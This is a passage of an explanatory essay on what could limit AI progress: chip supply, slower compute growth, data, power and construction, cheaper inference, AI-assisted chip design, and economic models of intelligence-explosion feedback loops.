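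Chip supply sets a further limit. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. Leading developers can increase their compute faster than world supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI thinks they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total production. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so production could not speed up much without large changes in the economy.

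The table shows how long a tenfold increase in training compute would take under two scenarios, one in which spending keeps growing 3.5-fold a year and one in which it grows only 3 percent a year, roughly in line with the economy. The 25 percent rate for chips is the earlier estimate of how fast GPUs have improved, excluding their main one-time gains.

| Yearly gain in chip price-performance | Spending grows 3.5x a year | Spending grows 3% a year |
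|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1.4 years | 5.4 years |
| 25% | 1.6 years | 9 years |
| None | 1.8 years | 78 years |

Better chips make little difference to the speed of scaling while spending grows so fast. Once spending grows only as fast as the economy, better chips supply around 90 percent of the growth in physical compute. *Slowdown After 2028*, a blog post, reaches a similar result by a different method. It forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that another advance like that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

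Chip progress might slow at the same time, because companies pay for research out of their sales. If research effort stopped growing, density growth would fall from 35 percent a year to about 21 percent after ten years, according to the formula that Bloom and colleagues fitted to transistor density. Public money would then make up for more missing industry research funding than it does during a boom.

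### What a compute slowdown would do to AI

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how slower growth in compute would affect the time horizon. They started from the trends that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 and that the compute OpenAI used for training and experiments grew at a roughly constant rate. They reconstructed OpenAI's compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, partly by guessing which chips it had used and how fully it had used them.

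In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and the better algorithms that help to raise it come from experiments, which also use compute. This gives:

growth of horizon = s × (1 + a) × growth of compute

All growth rates here are logarithmic. A 1 percent increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by *s* percent, and algorithms improve at *a* times the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that *s* is 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for *a* at OpenAI.

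If compute grows fourfold a year (a round figure for illustration), algorithms improve 3.7-fold and effective compute grows about 15-fold. The horizon then grows 3.4-fold a year, doubling every 6.8 months. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon doubles every 13.6 months.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information. In the forecast, compute grows at nearly its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Models would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. An 80 percent success rate on these tasks would come seven years later than under the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

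The forecast assumes that computation per dollar keeps improving as fast as it did from 2018 to 2025, so weaker chip progress would make the delays longer. If spending grows by 3 percent a year, the formula gives a rough doubling time for the horizon of 1.8 years when chips improve by 49 percent a year, 3.1 years at 25 percent, and 26 years when chips do not improve.

These results assume that growth in compute caused the growth in the horizon. Two series that both rise steadily for six years will fit each other well whether or not one causes the other. OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, by about 1.6-fold a year. When Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, so including them made little difference.

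They also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each family's developer used much the same methods for every size, so compute is the main difference. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, and a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within groups. They estimated many of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them directly. The comparison is evidence that more training compute lengthens the horizon, but it can't show that better algorithms depend on compute.

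The line also flattened slightly for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability rose from two years to seven. In that case, better chips would improve AI less, though any shortage of compute would last longer.

More recent data suggest that the horizon may now double in as little as four months. If training compute still grows fivefold a year, its growth can't explain the acceleration. Developers may have increased other kinds of compute faster, or they may have found better methods, in which case the forecast relies too heavily on compute.

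### Whether better algorithms need more compute

If algorithms can improve without more computation, a compute slowdown would slow AI progress much less. An earlier study estimated that training algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by removing modern features from small models one at a time. Their results, combined with published estimates for features they did not test, accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

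They attribute most of the gap to the amount of compute. They extrapolate from their experiments to 2023 compute budgets and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from the LSTM to an early transformer accounts for 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and training text for a further 3.7-fold. Both changes help more at larger scales, and together they account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured logarithmically.

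Someone who compares each year's largest models with an LSTM will find that algorithms keep improving, even if nobody has invented anything since the transformer. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, this comparison shows improvement of 63 percent a year, while comparing with an ordinary transformer shows none. The extrapolation is very long, though, and sensitive to the exponent they measured for LSTMs.

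On the other side, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computation their inventors used. A limit of eight H100 chips would still have allowed about half of them, as would a limit on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Nine used a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and did not require training a whole model.

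But the computation used to develop the other innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. Barnett's count also leaves out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale. If the trends continue, developing the median new innovation in 2028 would take the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s, so a tight limit on computation could slow progress more than it would have in the past.

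The two studies measure different things and may both be right. The experiments in the original transformer paper took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 could do in 11 hours at full speed. But developers got most of the transformer's benefit only when they trained much larger models. Cheaper chips may therefore matter less for coming up with ideas than for testing them at scale and using them.

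In Tadepalli's model, AI systems do the research themselves on a fixed stock of chips. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of simulations, but the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments.

### Which limit comes first

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, review what could slow AI's progress from human-level systems to systems more capable than large organisations of experts. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, combining 1.5-fold growth from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and threefold from algorithms. Hardware contributes 17 percent of this growth on a logarithmic scale. They think diminishing returns or hard limits on effective compute might determine how capable AI becomes, but they also take several other limits seriously and don't claim to know which will matter most.

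People who think compute is the main limit often cite the field's history, in which general methods that use a lot of computation have tended to beat methods built on human expertise. Genewein and colleagues add a theoretical argument based on AIXI, a hypothetical agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it observes and does best on average across all computable tasks. Training a large network to predict a wide range of data can be seen as roughly approximating part of AIXI, which suggests that present methods could become much more capable with enough computation. However, AIXI is impossible to compute, and brute-force approximations need enormous increases in computation for small gains.

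#### Data

Data may run short before compute does. According to the Chinchilla study, developers should increase a model's size and its training text in equal proportion. Because training compute depends on the product of the two, ten times as much compute requires about 3.2 times as much text. If compute grew fivefold every year, developers would need about 2.2 times as much text each year, and people do not write good new text nearly that fast. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality text later this decade.

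Developers can use computation to make some of the missing data. For example, they can let a model attempt a mathematics problem many times, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model on those. Cheaper chips directly help with this. The method works less well where software can't check the answers, and models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can get worse. If compute grew by only 53 percent a year, as in the slowdown scenario with fast chip progress, the need for text would grow by a more manageable 24 percent a year.

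#### Power and construction

In its 2024 estimate for 2030, Epoch AI treated electricity as the first limit on training runs. It has since put more weight on construction time. It estimates that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year, building a very large data centre two to three years, and building a new leading-edge chip factory four to five years. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it.

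Investors are also unlikely to spend a thousand times as much at once, because the return is uncertain. They will probably build in stages and wait for results from each stage before starting the next, so longer projects delay every later stage. On past trends, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects these delays to push that to about 2035. Urgent projects can go much faster, as when xAI finished a build in 122 days, and applying for permits before funding is secured would also save time.

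Both limits make efficient chips more valuable, because these chips can do more computation at the same site. A chip that needed a new kind of factory would lose some of this advantage.

#### The learning method

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they get. He thinks a machine has to learn how the physical world behaves, largely from sensory data such as video, and use that knowledge to plan its actions. If he is right, more computation for predicting text would bring AI closer to a ceiling that better chips can't raise.

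Genewein and colleagues discuss a related idea, the abstraction barrier, which they credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn mostly from concepts that people have already put into words. A model trained on an equally large amount of text containing only pre-Newtonian science seems unlikely to arrive at general relativity. It would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation, which people developed by observing and testing the world. A system that had to form new concepts in the same way would be limited partly by the speed of physical experiments.

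The paper also reports fairly broad agreement that training a large network and then freezing its weights is not enough for human-level AI. But Genewein and colleagues think the missing abilities, such as continuing to learn after training, may come from additions to current methods. Reasoning models are one such addition, and they improved quickly. The steady rise of the capability index is evidence against a ceiling at the level of current models, but it is weaker evidence about LeCun's claim, because the tests mostly cover problems whose answers people already know how to check.

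Even if LeCun is right, chip research would still be useful. Researchers would need computation to test other methods, and learning from video takes a lot of it.

These limits could apply at different times. Money, power and construction seem most likely to hold back the largest training runs over the next few years. If text runs short, developers can partly make up for it with more compute in fields where answers are easy to check. The learning method itself could reach a limit at any point, and there is no good way to forecast this from past trends.

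### What cheap inference adds

Cheaper computation would make existing models more useful even if larger training runs stopped producing better ones. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI has found that it falls 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Chips that improve 1.49-fold a year account for a sixth to a quarter of a 5- to 10-fold decline, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from smaller and better models, more efficient software and price competition.

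Genewein and colleagues start from a cautious estimate that the cost of a given piece of AI work falls fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If chips were the only thing improving, by 49 percent a year, the same work would still cost about $19 million after ten years. Chip progress alone would therefore make today's most expensive AI work affordable for many companies, but not for most individuals.

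Lower prices also let a model solve problems it usually gets wrong. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a 99 percent chance in about 460. If prices fell fourfold each year, 100 attempts would cost as much after 3.3 years as one does now. With better chips alone, this would take 11.5 years.

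Having a model attempt a problem many times helps only if there is a way to recognise a correct answer. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests, but a company can't try hundreds of business strategies and keep the best one. Extra attempts also don't help if the model has no chance of success, for instance because the task requires a concept it has never learned.

Developers could also run millions of copies of a model and divide work among them, the way a large organisation divides work among its staff. Genewein and colleagues think such a group might be far more capable than any of its members, even if each were about as capable as a person. Human organisations benefit from people with different skills and knowledge, so it is unclear how much identical copies would gain from working together.

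Some of the savings would also go into larger, more expensive models. This is especially likely where people use AI against each other, as in attacking and defending computer networks. Cheaper computation helps both sides, and each may need the best available model to keep up with the other.

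## AI systems that design chips

Larger chip research budgets have mostly paid for more engineers, whose wages rise over time. If AI systems did the engineers' work, the budget would pay for computation instead, which gets cheaper. Computing performance per dollar is rising 49 percent a year, so a fixed budget would buy about that much more AI labour each year, even if the AI itself never improved. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, research effort has to grow only about 7 percent a year to keep chips improving at their historical rate. AI could also finish designs sooner, because it can work around the clock.

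This kind of feedback already exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better chips powering better chip-design tools. The change would be that AI does a larger share of the research, and so far it has taken over only parts of the design work.

### What AI has designed so far

Engineers first decide what a chip should do and describe its circuits in a programming language for hardware. They check the description for errors, and software turns it into logic gates. In the next stage, physical design, they decide where everything goes on the silicon and how the wires run. Then a factory makes the chip. Engineers have used software in most of these stages for decades, so AI has to outperform both people and good existing programs.

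#### AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip automates one step of physical design, the placement of large blocks such as memories. It puts the blocks on a grid one at a time, and a conventional program then arranges the smaller components around them. AlphaChip learns by trial and error to improve a score based on wire length and on how crowded the components and wires are. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared an early version with two existing programs and with a layout that a production team had refined over several weeks. The developers claimed in *Nature* in 2021 that the method took under six hours and matched or beat human designers on all key measures.

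Other researchers could not fully reproduce this. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, compared AlphaChip with several alternatives, including simulated annealing, an old method that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it runs. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Google's researchers had objected that the group's first tests did not train AlphaChip on other chips beforehand, used too little computing power and covered outdated manufacturing processes. Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work with Google's own pre-trained model, twice the suggested training time and newer processes. They got better scores than Google's published reference on Google's public test case, so they were probably running the program correctly.

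The table shows their results for a four-core processor in a 45-nanometre process. Processor-hours count each GPU as ten ordinary processors.

| Method | Wire length | Power | Running time | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 100% | 4.57 W | 64 hours | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 87% | 4.51 W | 11 hours | 896 |
| Commercial program from Cadence | 70% | 4.43 W | 20 minutes | 2.6 |
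| Human experts | 78% | 4.47 W | Under 12 hours | Not applicable |

Annealing gave shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine combinations of design and process, but AlphaChip did better in six on the total time by which signals missed their deadlines. The Cadence program gave the shortest wires in eight. Igor Markov, who wrote the 2014 review of computing limits, has also published a critical analysis of the *Nature* results.

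Google says it has used AlphaChip to design its own chips and that outside chipmakers have extended the method. That shows the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that another program would have done worse. Google had not released all the data and code by November 2025, so outsiders couldn't repeat the original comparison. Cheng and colleagues did not test a newer version that combines AlphaChip with another placement program, because they wanted to test the original claim.

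The dispute matters little for AI's long-run capability. In the table, the best layout has 30 percent less wire than AlphaChip's but uses only 3 percent less power. Better placement of large blocks helps, but it is a tiny part of the 200-fold improvement that CMOS may still allow.

#### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works at an earlier stage of chip design, on the description of the circuit. A language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Google applied it to an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices, and AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits. Google's chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked and planned to use the change in an upcoming TPU.

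Google published no figure for the area or power saved, and its researchers acknowledged that a conventional tool later in the design process had found the same saving. AlphaEvolve had a clearer effect on software, where it made one matrix-multiplication routine 23 percent faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent. Google could use that improvement immediately on chips it already owned.

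#### Agents that design whole processors

In 2026, developers began using AI agents to carry a chip design through many stages. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (2026) describes a shift from language models that write circuit code to models that direct existing design tools. Cadence launched a commercial agent of this type, ChipStack, in February.

The most ambitious claims come from Verkor, a team whose papers are cited in *CHIA* (2026), an open-source framework for research on AI hardware design. Verkor reported that its agent, Design Conductor, had built a 1.5-gigahertz processor without human help, and that the processor could run Linux. A second version took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models. In November, *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026) described software that improves an out-of-order processor core on its own. An out-of-order core runs each instruction as soon as its data are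 ready.

These are the developers' own results, and none of the designs seems to have been manufactured. A design can pass every simulation and still fail as a physical chip. A 1.5-gigahertz processor is also far simpler than a leading AI accelerator, and clock speed is a poor measure of how much work a processor does. Shared tests are only now appearing. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tests agents on 353 physical design tasks, and *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning* (2026) studies the kind of layouts that companies need.

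| System | Design stage | Reported result | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | Placing large blocks | Layouts as good as or better than experts' | Cheng and colleagues found experts and older programs mostly better |
| AlphaEvolve | Circuit description | Unnecessary bits removed | None known, though Google's designers checked it |
| Design Conductor | Whole processor design | Processor, then an accelerator in 80 hours | None known |

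All of this work concerns what to build with existing transistors. Better designs could bring chips closer to the CMOS limit but would not change that limit.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if AI took over all of this research, including the work on manufacturing. It describes three loops in which better AI helps produce still better AI. The table combines the delays in that paper with estimates from a companion paper by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which they call a rough research note.

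| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Output doublings per doubling of research | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI developers | About 3 months to train a model | About 1.2 | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make the chips | About 4, or less near physical limits | 65% |
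| Chip production | Building and running factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | Above 1 | 80% |

Each percentage is for one loop alone and assumes that regulation and other human decisions don't interfere. Forethought expects software research to be automated first. AI developers have all the data they need about their own work and can quickly test new algorithms on a computer. Chip researchers often learn from experienced colleagues rather than written material, and they need physical experiments to test their ideas.

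#### The condition for acceleration

Davidson and colleagues test for acceleration using r, the number of times output doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above one.

Suppose AI does all chip research, and the rate at which it does research is proportional to chip quality. Each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the one before. Here r is the number of times chip quality doubles when total research doubles. If r is 1, chips become twice as good, so each doubling of research takes the same time. If r is 2, chips become four times as good, and the next doubling takes half as long. If r is 0.5, chips become only 1.4 times as good, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long.

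Davidson and colleagues start with an estimate of about 5 for r, the number of times computation per dollar doubles for each doubling of total hardware research. Bloom and colleagues' data on transistor density give nearly the same figure. Davidson and colleagues then assume that thinking accounts for 60 percent of research inputs, with equipment and materials making up the rest, which lowers r to 3. They double it to 6 because better chips allow AI developers to train better models as well as run more copies. Finally, they lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first.

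The result is less certain if the starting figure is lower. In Epoch's GATE model, doubling chip research eventually yields only about 1.8 doublings, ignoring physical limits.

| Step | Davidson and colleagues | Same steps from GATE's figure |
|---|---|---|
| All research inputs | 5 | 1.8 |
| Thinking only | 3 | 1.1 |
| Better chips also train better models | 6 | 2.2 |
| Easy improvements run out | 4 | 1.4 |

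Without the step for better models, the final figures would be 2 and 0.7, so using GATE's figure, progress accelerates only if that step is included. GATE assumes a similar trade-off between training and running a model, but nobody has measured that trade-off for chip research. Davidson and colleagues expect r to fall below one eventually, as chips approach physical limits.

The loops can also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy in which AI did all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth became explosive within six years, partly because higher output paid for more research. The paper found that bottlenecks did not change this result as long as AI kept taking over tasks fast enough. Sceptics about hardware research doubt that assumption most.

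#### Research that can't be done in parallel

Even if r is above one, a sudden increase in research may not produce equally sudden progress, because some experiments can't be planned until others have finished. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a lack of research has usually held technology back, but that dividing the work could become the main difficulty if AI made research abundant.

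AI could transform chipmaking quickly if ten times as much research made progress ten times as fast. If the rate of progress instead scales with research to the power of 0.75, an exponent that Bloom and colleagues considered, ten times as much research would make progress 5.6 times as fast. With GATE's central value of 0.14, progress would be only 1.4 times as fast.

### Faster designs and new manufacturing processes

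AI can save a much larger share of the time needed for a new chip design than for a new manufacturing process, because the design needs far less physical work. Suppose a new chip for an existing factory takes a year of design and a year of manufacturing and testing, while a new process takes three years of design and analysis and nine years of experiments, toolmaking and factory work. These figures are invented, but the 12-year total for the process matches the time the FinFET took after Berkeley's demonstration.

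| Project | Time now | If AI does the thinking 10 times as fast | If thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chip, existing process | 2 years | 1.1 years | 1 year |
| New process | 12 years | 9.3 years | 9 years |

A company that halved its design cycle could bring out new architectures twice as often and adapt them to new AI models sooner. It would still depend on other companies for better transistors and memory.

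Dettmers goes further and says even a superintelligence couldn't speed up memory development, which he considers the main obstacle to better GPUs. He is right that better reasoning doesn't move a test wafer through a factory any faster. But engineers also choose which wafers to make, and better choices could save years. If they halved the nine years of physical work in the example, and AI also did the thinking 10 times as fast, the new process would take under five years.

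The history of EUV lithography supports both views. Engineers knew for years how bright the light source had to be but could not build one that bright. Part of the solution was to hit each droplet of tin with two laser pulses instead of one, an idea that a very capable AI might have suggested earlier. But someone would still have had to build the laser, test it and keep it running in a factory.

Forethought accepts that ASML's research takes longer to reach production than Nvidia's, and that materials science can take even longer. It argues that the fastest kinds of research would be automated first, and that the resulting AI would then find ways to shorten the other delays. This is plausible for delays caused by planning and analysis, but less so for steps whose duration depends on chemistry or construction.

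*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the same problem for algorithms. If a task consists of two necessary processes and AI improves only one, progress spurts and then stalls, because nearly all the remaining cost is in the other process. The economists calculate that software progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch's capability index made AI research 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using AI, or about 9 percent per point. The economists think even that is too high, though they expect the effect to grow. They leave chip research to future work, and no comparable estimate for it seems to exist.

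### How delays limit the feedback

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the delay to the condition for acceleration. His measure is the ratio:

R = (share of the gain that reaches the next system × gain in research productivity) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

If R is above one, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. Designs that engineers can't verify or a factory can't make reduce the share that reaches production, which lowers R. In the basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress but doesn't change R. At any level of spending, the extra progress from feedback can't grow faster than ln R divided by the length of the cycle.

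If R is 2, for example, the extra progress can double at most once per cycle. Over ten years, that allows 40 doublings for software with a three-month cycle, five for chip designs that take two years, and less than one for a process that takes 12 years. This assumes a constant R, but Burtsev expects R to fall below one near the limits of any given approach. For chips, a new kind of hardware with a higher physical ceiling could raise R again.

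Slow growth in computing capacity could also hold back AI whose software was improving fast. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, the software takes about 12 years to advance from human-level AI to a far more capable system that needs 100 times as much computation. The scenario starts with twice the computation that human-level AI requires, so capacity has to grow 50-fold. At his assumed growth rate of 28 percent a year, this takes nearly 16 years and delays the more capable system by about four. At 49 percent a year, it would take about ten years and cause no delay.

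If the software loop became much faster than this, most of the progress would happen on existing chips. Forethought therefore expects whoever owns the most AI chips at that point to have a large advantage. Chip research would help only if its results had already reached data centres, so a project that finished in 2040 might come too late to affect that period, even if it later raised the physical ceiling.
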